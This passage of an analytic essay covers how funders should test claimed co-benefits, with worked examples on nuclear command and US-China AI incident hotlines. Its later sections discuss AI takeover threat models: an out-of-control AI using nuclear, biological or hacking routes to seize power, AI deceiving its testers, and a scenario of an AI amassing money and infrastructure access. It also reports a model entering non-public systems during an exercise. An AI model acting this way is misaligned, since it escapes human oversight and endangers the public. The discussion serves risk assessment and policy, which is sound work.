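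All of this applies when Eleanor is relying on an advocate's word. If Oliver produces a trial showing that opera tickets reduce depression, she can check the trial. Once she has checked it thoroughly, his motives add very little to what she knows about it. They still matter because he may have left out other evidence, such as two trials that found no effect. She should also avoid counting his bias twice. If she has already assumed a 60% chance that he would make the claim even if it were false, she shouldn't also lower her starting estimate because he is biased.

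Lewis accepts that ignoring a partisan is sometimes reasonable, because time is short and impartial sources exist. But he thinks Eleanor should usually keep talking to Oliver. She may be wrong about his bias, she may persuade him or others who are listening, and he may know something useful.

### Suspecting one's own side

We can easily explain away anyone who disagrees with us by finding something that might have biased them. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, calls this debunking and asks how often it can justify people in keeping their beliefs when others disagree. The difficulty is that we may be biased too. People, including children, often say that they are less prone to bias than others, and they can't all be right. Motivated reasoning generally feels objective to the person doing it, so if Eleanor thinks she is more objective than Oliver only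 because her own reasoning feels objective, Oliver has the same reason to think he is more objective than she is.

Thaler also found signs of this blindness. Some subjects could pay to receive a message before judging it. They valued the messages, so they seemed to know they would treat them as informative. But they valued messages on political topics no differently from messages on neutral ones. Thaler takes this to suggest they did not expect to distort what they learned.

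Accusations of bias also tend to provoke counter-accusations. If Eleanor says that Oliver is biased by his years at the opera, he can reply that she is biased by her narrow idea of what is good for people. Lewis warns that someone who is too quick to discount others as biased will only become more entrenched, because people usually judge who is biased partly by who disagrees with them.

Lewis could not think of good examples of suspicious convergence among people who work directly on the far future. A later commenter supplied one, the belief that building massive language models is both a good way to increase AI capabilities and the best thing for AI safety. Anyone who dismisses a nuclear expert's claims about AI as too convenient should apply the same standard to an AI company's claims about safety.

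Someone who rejects a convergence claim may also have a motive. A person who runs AI safety projects might lose money if funders decide that nuclear dialogues help AI safety just as much. Suppose such a critic has a 90% chance of denying that a nuclear project is near-optimal for AI safety if it isn't, and a 60% chance if it is. The denial should lower a 5% probability that the project is near-optimal only to about 3.4%. If a funder hears the nuclear advocate make the claim and the AI critic deny it, each for their own reasons, the two effects cancel and the probability returns to 5%.

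## Evidence to require before crediting a co-benefit

Eleanor can rarely prove that Oliver is biased, but she can decide what evidence to ask him for. A sensible procedure has seven steps, starting with the easiest because it sometimes makes the other six unnecessary.

Suppose Eleanor has $1 million to give and now cares about the arts as well as human welfare. Oliver wants her to pay for free seats at the opera, which he says also relieve depression. The best project she can find for welfare alone is a therapy charity, which would use the money to treat 5,000 people, of whom 1,000 would recover because of it. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

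### Step 1: Find the break-even share

Eleanor decides that the free seats' benefit to the arts is worth as much to her as 700 recoveries. The therapy charity would achieve 1,000 recoveries, so the opera has to relieve enough depression to make up the other 300, which is 30% of the charity's total. This percentage is the break-even share, which is how large a co-benefit must be to change the decision, as a fraction of what the dedicated alternative achieves per dollar.

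In general, let v be the project's value per dollar on its first goal, and w the value per dollar of the dedicated alternative, in the same units. If the co-benefit is a share s of w, the project is worth v + sw in total. This equals w when

s = 1 − v/w.

| Project's value on its first goal | Break-even share | Chance of reaching it, correlation 0.12 | Chance of reaching it, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
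| A quarter of w | 75% | 2% | 12% |
| Half of w | 50% | 4% | 18% |
| Nine-tenths of w | 10% | 23% | 60% |
| More than w | None | Not needed | Not needed |

The last two columns show estimates, from the earlier bell-curve model, of how often the best of a hundred projects for one goal would have a large enough co-benefit for another. The estimates assume that the best project for the second goal is worth 50 times the median one, as in Ord's health data.

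The less a project does for its first goal, the stronger the claim about its second goal must be to justify the project. Modest claims are often true, but very strong ones are the least likely to be. So advocates of weak projects have the most reason to exaggerate. For a donor who cares only about the second goal, v is zero and the break-even share is 100%.

The formula assumes that the dedicated alternative does nothing for the first goal. Otherwise, the alternative's benefit to that goal should be subtracted from v. For example, if some recovered patients took up singing, and Eleanor valued that as much as 50 recoveries, the opera's advantage on the arts would fall to 650 and the break-even share would rise to 35%.

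Choosing between two projects for the same first goal is much easier. Suppose Eleanor values the artistic benefit of a theatre's free seats as much as 690 recoveries from depression, and that of the opera's as much as 700. The theatre would match the opera if it also led to 10 more recoveries than the opera did, which is only 1% of what the therapy charity achieves. Only the difference between the two co-benefits counts, so if both projects give seats to the same sort of people and have the same effect on them, their co-benefits cancel out.

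Regulators often apply a looser test. *Co-Benefits and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues, 2020) examined all the major rules that the US Environmental Protection Agency issued under the Clean Air Act from 1997 to 2019. In nearly half, co-benefits determined whether the quantified benefits exceeded the costs. A regulator who asks whether a rule is better than no rule can count every co-benefit in the rule's favour, but a donor with a fixed budget also has to consider what else the money could do.

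It is a bad sign if an advocate praises a co-benefit at length but can't name a decision that it would change.

### Step 2: Ask for a causal path with a number at each link

Oliver should be able to explain how money for seats turns into less depression:

1. The $1 million pays for 40,000 free seats.
2. These go to 20,000 people, who attend twice each.
3. One in ten of them, or 2,000 people, has depression.
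4. One in five of those, or 400 people, recovers because of the opera.

Writing the path down shows which link the claim depends on most, which here is the last one. The therapy charity also cures one in five of the people it treats, so Oliver is claiming that two evenings at the opera work as well as a course of therapy. He may have a small trial that suggests this, but Eleanor now knows to ask about that link.

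She can also start by calculating the break-even share. She needs 300 recoveries from 2,000 people, so the opera would have to cure 15% of them. If she doesn't believe it could, she can reject the claim without knowing the true figure.

Small exaggerations multiply along a path. If Oliver overstates each of four links by a quarter, his total is about 2.4 times too high.

Each number should include only what wouldn't have happened anyway. The UK's Department for Transport's *Value for Money Framework* (2024) requires officials to compare every proposal with a "without-scheme" case, in which the government goes ahead only with what it has already committed to. If half of Oliver's audience would have bought tickets, he can claim only half of the recoveries.

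People may also respond to a co-benefit by doing less themselves, which Aldy and colleagues call regulatory rebound. Suppose a law already limits emissions of one pollutant, and a new rule on a second pollutant also reduces the first. Companies can then relax their other efforts on the first pollutant until emissions return to the legal limit, leaving no co-benefit. Similarly, a nuclear project might pay for an AI workshop that another funder was about to support. The co-benefit would then depend on what the other funder did with the money it saved.

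Proposals often use vague verbs where they lack a number. If a proposal says that a project "fosters" trust or "raises awareness", it probably hasn't shown that the project's effects reach the second goal.

### Step 3: Compare with the dedicated alternative

The 400 recoveries are 40% of the therapy charity's 1,000, which is less impressive than it would be if the alternative were nothing. That share is still above the break-even share of 30%, so the opera is ahead for now.

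An advocate can inflate this share by choosing a weak rival. Eleanor cares about welfare, and treating depression is only one way to improve it. If she finds a malaria charity that does twice as much for welfare as the therapy charity, the opera's share falls from 40% to 20%. The break-even share rises from 30% to 65%, because the opera's value for the arts is now smaller relative to the rival's value for welfare.

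Critics of US air pollution rules have made a stronger demand. Much of the estimated benefit of a rule on mercury from power stations came from reducing fine soot, and they argued that regulating soot directly would have achieved this more cheaply. Aldy and colleagues reply that a cheaper rule aimed at soot would remove less mercury. So the argument for targeting the co-benefit directly holds in general only if you ignore the benefits of addressing the original target.

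This is a good reply, and the break-even share accounts for it by crediting the project with v. It would be unfair to reject the opera just because therapy relieves more depression, but equally wrong to count the opera's artistic value and co-benefit while ignoring that the same money could pay for therapy.

The alternative also has to be one that somebody will carry out. In May 2020 the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew its finding that regulating the power stations' mercury was "appropriate and necessary", because it had decided not to count the reduction in soot. Weeks earlier, it had proposed not to tighten the national standard for soot. Eleanor can just donate to the therapy charity, but an official who rejects a project because a better one is conceivable may end up with neither.

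### Step 4: Search equally hard for harms to the second goal

Someone who looks only for benefits will find a net benefit even when there isn't one. Suppose a project has five side effects on the second goal, each equally likely to help or harm it by 10% of what the dedicated alternative achieves. On average, these effects cancel out. An advocate who lists only the helpful ones will on average report a total co-benefit of 25%.

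The White House budget office already tells US agencies to identify both "undesirable side-effects and ancillary benefits" of a proposed rule, as Aldy and colleagues explain. Rules can cause harms far from the problem they target. Economists have found that rules on hazardous waste increased air pollution, and that a limit on overfishing worsened pollution from fishmeal plants. A scrubber that removes sulphur from a coal plant's smoke uses energy, so it can slightly increase carbon dioxide emissions.

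For the opera, Eleanor could ask whether free evening performances draw people away from a support group, or whether the opera house would hire the therapist who runs it. For work on nuclear weapons and AI, she might ask whether a project takes scarce officials away from AI policy, or gives a government ideas for using AI more aggressively. If an assessment lists no harms, usually nobody looked for any. One fix is to pay a second person to spend as many hours looking for harms as the advocate spent looking for benefits.

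### Step 5: Ask what the advocate would redesign

Lewis complained about donors who kept recommending the same animal charities after their goals had changed. That complaint suggests a test for any co-benefit: if it were as important as the advocate says, the advocate would want to change the project to get more of it.

By Oliver's own figures, relieving depression provides 400 of the opera's 1,100 units of value. Suppose that giving out the seats through family doctors would double the share of depressed people in the audience but reduce the artistic value by 100 units. The redesigned project would then be worth 600 + 800 = 1,400 units, well above the therapy charity. If Oliver isn't interested in the redesign, he probably doesn't believe his figures, or doesn't care much about depression.

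Some American fuel laws pass this test. Congress created fuel economy standards in 1975, after an oil shock, to reduce fuel consumption. In 2007, when it added the goal of cutting greenhouse gases, it set tougher standards and told the government to list emissions on new-car labels. It also revised its biofuel targets, which it had introduced to save oil, to require several categories of low-carbon fuel.

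An advocate may have a good reason to leave the intervention unchanged. Closing a coal plant for the sake of the climate already does all it can for clean air. In other cases, a change's drawbacks might outweigh its benefits. But the advocate should be able to say which changes they considered.

Small changes are weak evidence of a co-benefit because they require people to give up almost nothing. Examples include Oliver adding a talk on depression before the performance, or a nuclear conference adding a session on AI. Oliver's change would be more convincing if he gave something up to pay for it, such as a famous soprano.

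### Step 6: Ask specialists in the second cause

People who work on the second cause should review the claimed co-benefit, because they know that cause's dedicated alternatives and which promising links have failed before. They should have no stake in the first cause. The Department for Transport has a similar rule for its least certain economic estimates. Before these can enter a project's benefit-cost ratio, someone outside the organisation promoting the project must normally review the modelling, and the reviewer must be independent of the team preparing the business case.

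Reviewers tend to be polite about a project when asked only whether it might help. Eleanor will learn more by giving three mental health researchers short descriptions of ten projects, including the opera, and asking them to estimate how many recoveries each would produce per million dollars. If they don't know which project she is considering, they have less reason to overrate or underrate it, even if they are specialists who might lose funding to a rival.

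She can also ask whether a mental health funder would share the cost. If Oliver is right, a funder who paid $400,000 of the $1 million would get 400 recoveries, as many as the therapy charity would produce with the same money. A refusal isn't conclusive, because the funder may expect the opera to go ahead anyway and prefer to get the benefit for free. But if several funders who know the field wouldn't pay even 10% of the cost, a claimed share of 40% is hard to believe.

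A review by people from the first cause can look independent but be of little use. Five opera directors from other cities have no stake in Oliver's opera house, but they may share his enthusiasm and know no more than he does about depression.

### Step 7: Shrink what remains

Even if Oliver's 40% survives all of this, Eleanor shouldn't use it as it stands, because his evidence for the last link is a trial with about 18 people in each group. If 40% of the operagoers and 20% of the others recovered, the difference of 20 percentage points has a standard error of about 15 points. For 2,000 people, that is a standard error of 300 recoveries, or 30% of the therapy charity's total.

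Shrinkage combines the estimate with what Eleanor expected beforehand. titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, explains a formula for this in plain terms:

- Adjusted estimate = a × claimed value + (1 − a) × expected value
- a = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)

The weight a falls from 1 toward 0 as errors grow relative to the real differences between projects. Suppose projects like Oliver's typically have a share of 5%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. His estimate has an error of 30 points, so a = 1 / (1 + 3²) = 0.1. The adjusted share is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5% = 8.5%. That is well below the 30% Eleanor needs, so she should fund therapy.

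The expected share of 5% needs a basis. In the bell-curve model, with the best project again worth 50 times the median, the typical share is about 3% when the correlation is 0.12 and, as before, about 14% when it is 0.5. The gap between two independent estimates is a useful guide to the size of the error. If they differ by about 40 points, each probably has an error of roughly 30 points.

Better evidence can justify a much larger credit. If a bigger study also found a share of 40%, but with an error of only 5 points, then a would be 0.8 and the adjusted share would be 33%, enough for the opera to win.

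Evaluators already make adjustments like this. According to titotal, GiveWell multiplies the estimated benefit of treating children for worms by 0.13, because the evidence that treatment raises their incomes comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment, whose results some people find implausibly large. titotal thinks a second discount for the same problem would be a mistake. Similarly, if specialists have already replaced Oliver's figure with a lower one, Eleanor should shrink their figure according to their likely error, not his.

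Coverage Critic (2019) objects to treating all uncertainty as if it were a precise probability, and the numbers in Eleanor's formula are partly guesses. But she only needs to know whether any reasonable choice of numbers would change her decision. If she expects a share of 14% instead of 5%, and doubles the spread to 20 points, the adjusted share is still only 22%. If these changes had moved it across 30%, the formula couldn't have settled the matter.

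### The optimizer's curse

Shrinkage is particularly important when someone has searched for a co-benefit after choosing the project. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the underlying problem. People who pick the option with the highest estimate will on average be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased, because an option is more likely to come top if its estimate is too high.

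Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives a simple case in which all the options are worth zero and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of three estimates then averages 0.85, and the highest of thirty averages about 2.

The curse weakens when the options' true values differ, but less than Smith and Winkler first reported. In their 2007 correction, a decision-maker choosing among three options with true values one standard deviation apart picks the best one 73% of the time, but still overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 on average, more than twice the figure in the original paper.

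Suppose Oliver had considered ten causes the opera might serve, including depression, crime and pandemics. If the opera achieves 5% of what the dedicated alternative does for each cause, and his estimates have errors of 30 percentage points, the best-looking of the ten will appear to achieve about 50%. He can then report that figure without dishonesty or motivated reasoning. Eleanor should therefore ask which other causes he looked at and what he found. If he named depression before looking at any evidence, and would have told her about a disappointing result, this source of error disappears.

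Funders can make the same mistake when they compare proposals. Suppose they rank projects by estimated total value, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 10 points for the main benefit and 30 for the co-benefit. The variances (the squares of these) are 100 and 900, so about 90% of the overestimate in the winning total will come from the co-benefit.

The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes a naive estimate of the result too optimistic, but doesn't mean the person is making bad decisions. If all the estimates are equally noisy, the option that looks best is still the best bet. If some are much noisier than others, it may not be. titotal simulated 30 projects with the same spread of true effects, but made the estimation errors four times as large for half of them. The project with the highest estimate came from the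 noisier half 93% of the time. Choosing the best-looking project from the other half would have saved nearly twice as many lives.

In titotal's simulation, the project chosen after shrinkage came from the better-measured half 90% of the time. Co-benefits tend to be in the noisier half, because people usually study a project's main purpose first. If two projects look equally good in total, Eleanor should prefer the one whose value comes mostly from its main purpose, unless someone has studied the other project's co-benefit unusually well.

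### How much evidence each claim needs

Demanding a large trial for every claimed co-benefit would be wasteful. The Department for Transport instead sorts a transport project's effects by how well people can measure them. It counts "established" effects, such as shorter journeys, first, then "evolving" ones, such as changes in how many people work. "Indicative" effects, such as people moving to more productive jobs, come last, alongside effects that nobody has priced, such as those on biodiversity. Decision-makers can therefore see what a project is worth without the less certain benefits.

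Similarly, a funder can first value the project without the co-benefit, then ask for evidence that matches the strength of the co-benefit claim. The middle column of this table again assumes that the best project for the second goal is worth 50 times the median one.

| Claim about the second goal | Smallest share it implies | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|
| The project has some co-benefit | Above 0% | A plausible causal path, and a search for harms that finds nothing larger |
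| It does well | 2% | A number at each link, and a comparison with typical projects for the second goal |
| It is near-optimal | About 25% | An estimate by independent specialists that stays high after shrinkage, and changes made for the second goal or a good reason for making none |
| It is the best option | 100% | A direct search for the best project for the second goal, by people with no stake in the first, that puts this one at the top |

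Even a true claim may not be enough to change Eleanor's mind. A near-optimal project with a share of 25% would fall short of the 30% she needs. She should therefore check both columns, one to judge whether the claim is believable and the other to judge whether it would change her mind.

### Whether these standards starve speculative fields

People who work on rare catastrophes could object that nobody can run a trial of preventing one, and that funders who credit only measurable effects will favour safe, familiar projects. This worry has some basis in experience. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025), a review of the British government's rules for appraising projects, found them ineffective at assessing transformational change and said decision-makers were still emphasising benefit-cost ratios too much. The Treasury promised better guidance on appraising such change and said it doesn't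 endorse arbitrary thresholds for the ratios.

The seven steps apply only to the part of a project's case that depends on a co-benefit. A donor who thinks AI is extremely dangerous can still fund a speculative AI safety project because of what it might do for AI safety. If a nuclear project is worth funding for its effect on nuclear risk alone, donors need no evidence of its co-benefit.

A fair comparison treats the dedicated alternative in the same way. In a speculative field, its estimated value is also noisy, and it is subject to the optimizer's curse because someone picked it as the best of many. If shrinkage reduces the therapy charity's expected recoveries from 1,000 to 800, the break-even share falls from 30% to 12.5%. Some uncertainty also affects both projects equally. For example, misjudging the probability of an AI catastrophe changes the value of the nuclear project's co-benefit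 and of the AI safety project by the same proportion, so the share stays the same.

Funders can also pay for better evidence, and the break-even share helps them decide when that is worthwhile. After shrinking Oliver's estimate to 8.5%, Eleanor still has an uncertainty of about 9.5 points. The chance that the true share exceeds the 30% she needs is only about 1%, so a study is unlikely to change her decision. If she needed only 10%, the chance would be about 44%, and a cheap study could be well worth the money.

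These standards will sometimes lead funders to underrate a co-benefit that turns out to be huge. In 1990 Congress authorised a trading scheme for sulphur dioxide emissions, mainly to reduce acid rain. Aldy and colleagues explain that most of its monetised benefits came instead from people breathing less fine soot. Few had appreciated this benefit at the time, and stronger evidence of the danger from soot came only later, from epidemiology. Funders following the seven steps would have given the co-benefit little credit in 1990 and much more once that evidence arrived.

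## Two test cases: human control of nuclear launch, and crisis hotlines

Supporters of nuclear arms control now often present it as work on AI as well. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) argues that the two dangers "can no longer be understood or governed in isolation". Keeping humans in control of nuclear launch and setting up crisis hotlines between rival governments have the best claim to reduce both dangers directly. Human control of launch does less for AI safety than its description suggests. Hotlines could do a good deal to reduce both dangers, but probably only if someone designs them for both.

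### Where AI enters nuclear command

NC3, short for nuclear command, control and communications, means the systems that warn of an attack and carry launch orders. In outline, it works like this:

1. Satellites and radars pick up something that could be a missile.
2. Officers judge whether it is a real attack.
3. They brief the country's leader, who talks to advisers and decides what to do.
4. Communication links carry any order to the crews of submarines, silos and aircraft, who check that it is genuine and carry it out.

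AI could be used at any of these steps, with very different effects. Lin (2025), in *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, notes that different functions of nuclear command call for different kinds of AI, and that adding AI to a function doesn't necessarily improve or worsen it.

Much of the current work concerns the first two steps. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi 2026) explains that American early-warning systems already track possible launches semi-automatically, and people interpret the results. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to find connections that analysts might miss.

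Scharre and Depp's *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though some progress continues, for instance in protecting NC3 from hackers. But AI can influence a nuclear decision without being part of NC3. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) points to AI's use in intelligence, targeting and cyber operations, all of which affect how leaders interpret a warning or an adversary's intentions.

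Some of these uses could make nuclear war less likely. Agahi suggests software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor. Technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

The danger is automation bias, in which people check less carefully when a machine seems reliable. In an invented example, a warning system raises ten false alarms a year and officers wrongly believe one in a thousand, so they make a mistake about once a century. Better software cuts the false alarms to two a year, but the officers come to trust it and wrongly believe one in a hundred. They now make a mistake about once every fifty years, so the country is twice as likely to act on a false alarm even though the software raises fewer of them.

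So banning AI from early warning would lose a real benefit, but better software alone isn't enough. Someone also has to make sure the officers stay sceptical.

### From a promise to working rules

China and the United States declared in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step. The Arms Control Association thinks the principle is necessary but insufficient, because governments haven't agreed on definitions or on a way to hold each other to it. A president who has six minutes to respond to a screen that reads "attack, 97% certain" is technically in control, but the decision rests mostly on the machine's assessment.

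The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. For example, a rule could require that officers see the sensor readings as well as the AI's verdict, or that a second team assess each warning without AI. Another could forbid connecting AI systems to the links that carry launch orders. The association's earlier editorial proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. It also asks nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would give people more time to think.

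The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear state to hold fail-safe reviews, in which independent experts periodically check that nuclear and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Earlier reviewers could assume that a system behaves largely as its designers intended and that engineers can test it adequately, but neither assumption is safe for AI. Qualified reviewers would also be hard to find, since the people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI.

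Reviewers also have no standard to apply. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025) reports that no existing framework credibly covers certifying and verifying AI in military systems, let alone in NC3. The institute is now working on norms and testing standards, with money from Longview.

How much credit a project deserves for all this depends on what governments would do without it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* predicts that AI won't start a nuclear war anytime soon. If few leaders want to hand AI the launch decision, a pledge not to do so changes little, and most of the value lies in rules about warnings and advice.

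*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) gives a reason to think that some leaders could be tempted to automate nuclear launch. The paper reports a survey experiment on British members of parliament and the general public, using a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on countries that came to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it. Such a threat normally sounds like a bluff because carrying it out would bring devastating retaliation, but it sounds less like one if a machine will launch regardless.

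A government could therefore gain from automation, so an agreement against it would restrain governments from something they might otherwise do. Automation would not need advanced AI. During the Cold War the Soviet Union deployed a system called Dead Hand, which would monitor for a nuclear attack and pass launch authority to a lower-level official if communication with the leadership failed.

### Two meanings of AI risk

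All this makes a reasonable case that human-control projects reduce the chance of nuclear war. Whether they also reduce "AI risk" depends on what the phrase means.

AI risk can mean that AI makes nuclear war more likely. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could do this by amplifying people's blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information in a crisis. The over-trusted warning system and the automated Russian threat are dangers of the same sort, since in each case the catastrophe is a nuclear war. An estimate of a project's effect on the chance of nuclear war already includes these dangers, so calling them AI risk doesn't create a second benefit.

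"AI risk" can also mean loss of control, where an advanced AI system pursues its own aims and people can't stop it. AI safety researchers work on this problem, and most of what they do is unrelated to nuclear weapons.

We can separate the two by asking how much of the project's claimed AI benefit would remain if no AI system ever escaped human control. Better-tested warning software would be just as useful in that case, so its benefit is a reduction in nuclear risk. But research that keeps AI systems from deceiving their developers would lose most of its value.

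The two dangers would combine if an out-of-control AI used nuclear weapons to take power. Michael Aird discusses this briefly in *8 possible high-level goals for work on nuclear risk* (2022), warning that he had hardly thought about it. Most nuclear policy work tries to make leaders less likely to order an attack, which Aird thinks is approximately useless against an AI that bypasses them. It could be more useful to change the size and structure of nuclear forces so that detonating many weapons over cities becomes harder or impossible. For instance, an AI that had broken into a command network couldn't launch warheads that crews have to fetch from a separate store and fit by hand.

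But Aird thinks it plausible that people worried about this scenario should mostly work on the AI itself. A misaligned AI could also take power with biological weapons or hacking, so closing the nuclear route would often just lead it to use another method. Aird still thinks some nuclear work could be worthwhile as an extra layer of defence, once there is more money and funders have taken the easier opportunities.

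Any estimate depends heavily on whether the AI could switch methods. Suppose nuclear weapons play a part in 10% of the ways an AI might take power, but in four-fifths of those it would have succeeded without them. Closing the nuclear route completely would remove only 2% of the takeover risk.

Aird also mentions a connection in the other direction, which is that nuclear conflict could trigger riskier development and deployment of AI. Preventing nuclear war could therefore help reduce loss of control, but this applies to every project that prevents nuclear war, including those that have nothing to do with AI.

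### The break-even share for human control

To find the break-even share for human control, take a lower risk of losing control of AI as the co-benefit and the best available AI safety project as the dedicated alternative. Nobody has measured the quantities involved, so these inputs are assumptions chosen only to show how the calculation works:

- A nuclear catastrophe and an AI catastrophe would be equally bad.
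- The chance of a nuclear catastrophe this century is 5%. A tenth of that depends on AI's role in nuclear decisions, and $1 million spent on rules for human control removes 0.1% of that tenth. This lowers nuclear risk by 5 in a million.
- The chance of a loss-of-control catastrophe is 10%, and $1 million spent on the best AI safety project removes 0.01% of it. This lowers AI risk by 10 in a million.

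The human-control project is worth 5 and the AI safety project 10, so the break-even share is 50%. To match the AI safety project, the human-control project would also have to lower the risk of losing control by 5 in a million. It could do so in three ways.

| Path to a lower risk of losing control | Assumption | Reduction, in millionths |
|---|---|---|
| An AI finds it harder to take power with nuclear weapons | 2% of AI risk depends on this route, and rules for officials remove 0.01% of that | 0.2 |
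| Testing methods carry over to other AI systems | A guess | 0.3 |
| Fewer nuclear wars that lead to reckless AI development | A nuclear war would raise AI risk from 10% to 20% | 0.5 |
| Total | | 1.0 |

The co-benefit is 10% of what the AI safety project achieves, well below 50%. A donor who cares equally about both risks should fund the AI safety project.

Someone who mixes up the two meanings of AI risk counts the same benefit twice. They credit the project with 5 for reducing nuclear risk and another 5 for reducing AI risk, because all the wars it prevents would have involved AI. The total is exactly the 50% the project needs, although it has lowered the chance of only one kind of catastrophe. A donor may prefer to count AI-triggered nuclear war as AI risk, but then has to leave it out of the total for nuclear risk.

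The figure for testing methods may be too high. A method for certifying software that classifies missile tracks probably won't help much with an AI agent that makes plans and might deceive its testers. Research on whether people scrutinise an AI's advice seems more likely to help with such an agent. The benefit may also be offset if certification makes governments more comfortable putting AI into NC3, because a misbehaving system would then have more places to do damage.

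Fail-safe reviews have a better claim than rules for officials, because a review that covers unauthorised use should also look at intruders. If reviews removed 0.1% of the nuclear route to an AI takeover instead of 0.01%, that path would be worth 2.0 instead of 0.2. The total would rise to 2.8 and the share to 28%, which is still not enough. But if the project were twice as good at reducing nuclear risk, it would be worth 10 on that goal alone and would need no co-benefit. A donor should therefore spend most of their time asking whether the rules would prevent a nuclear war.

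The AI co-benefit could still determine the choice between two nuclear projects of similar merit. On these figures, a project with the co-benefit would be the better choice even if a rival with no special connection to AI reduced nuclear risk by up to about 9% more.

The evidence supports, at most, the claim that human control of nuclear launch has some co-benefit for preventing loss of control of AI. If that co-benefit were 10% of the value of the best AI safety project, and the best project were worth 50 times the median, human control would do more for AI safety than the typical project. But the sources establish only that the three paths are plausible, and the sizes in the table are invented.

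### The case for an AI hotline

In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024), Christian Ruhl proposed a hotline for incidents involving both military and civilian AI. Ruhl manages a fund on global catastrophic risks at Founders Pledge, and the proposal builds on his research there into nuclear hotlines.

The model comes from the Cold War. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its messages by telegraph, and the ambassador later recalled praying that the messenger would go straight to the Western Union office and not stop to chat with a girl. The two governments set up a hotline the next year. In 1971 they agreed to use it to tell each other about accidents with nuclear weapons, and they also agreed to give warning of planned missile launches. Ruhl suggests a similar agreement for AI, which might include notice of major training runs and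 new AI-enabled military systems.

Ruhl describes two situations in which a call could help:

- An American autonomous weapon malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. The US military wants China's to know that whatever the weapon does next is unintended.
- China learns that an AI system from a company in a third country has begun to accumulate money on the stock markets and to seek access to critical infrastructure. China and the United States may have only minutes to act together.

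The first is a way to avoid an accidental war. The second is about loss of control, and a hotline could help with it even if nuclear weapons did not exist. Hotlines therefore address loss of control more directly than rules for nuclear command do. But a hotline can help with it only if somebody notices the incident in time, somebody answers the call, and the two governments know how to stop the system.

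Ruhl has a stake in this idea, because his fund, as he discloses, paid for a study developing one of the related proposals he cites. But specialists in AI policy have reached a similar conclusion. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing body in which the two countries would agree on definitions, share information, set procedures for reporting incidents and review incidents afterwards.

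### The channel agreed in 2026

The two governments have since adopted the idea. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports. They also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. The White House says the AI channel is for "super intelligence" incidents, which is President Trump's preferred name for AI, while China calls it a channel for AI incidents, according to the statements in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

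The channel is still mostly a plan. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements didn't specify who would staff it, which incidents the two sides should report or what either should do after an alert. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said only that each government should be able to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. The next round of talks was due in November. On 24 November, Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("China-US AI dialogue: what should be discussed next", 2026) still described the round as scheduled.

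In June 2026, during an internal exercise, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model reached any patient's records. If the service had been Chinese, it isn't clear whether Washington should have used the channel, because there is no threshold for when to use it. Officials would learn to ignore the channel if it carried too many trivial alerts, but they would lack practice with it if there were too few.

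The agreement also changes what a donor can achieve. A grant to promote the idea of an AI hotline could have had a large effect in 2024, but a similar grant now would mostly pay for something the governments have already promised. Work on thresholds, staffing and joint exercises looks more valuable, since the channel could easily fail without them.

### Why calls go unanswered

China and the United States opened a hotline between their capitals in 1998 and a telephone link between their militaries in 2008. These lines may be too slow for a modern crisis, and nobody can be confident they would work in a war. But the main difficulty is that China often doesn't answer. Ruhl cites the 2023 crisis over a Chinese spy balloon as an example. More generally, according to an article in War on the Rocks, Beijing has signed several agreements on crisis communications but rarely uses the links in a crisis.

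Hotlines have had successes. In 2020, when American officials learned that China's military feared a surprise attack, they reportedly used the military line to reassure it. Ruhl concedes that the overall effect of hotlines is hard to judge, because governments keep most crisis calls secret and nobody can observe what would have happened without the hotlines.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026) describes a workshop in Geneva where David Helvey, a former Pentagon official, offered an explanation. He said a hotline depends on trust, on both sides having a reason to talk, and on people who already have authority to speak for their government. Without authorised spokespeople and existing relationships, even the most resilient military line will fail if one side hesitates, and an officer who doesn't know what he may say has good reason not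 to answer.

Better equipment, including the institute's own project, CATALINK, can't make anyone reply. CATALINK is a design for a messaging device and a network that would keep working when other communications fail, which could be very useful in a war that had cut the usual cables.

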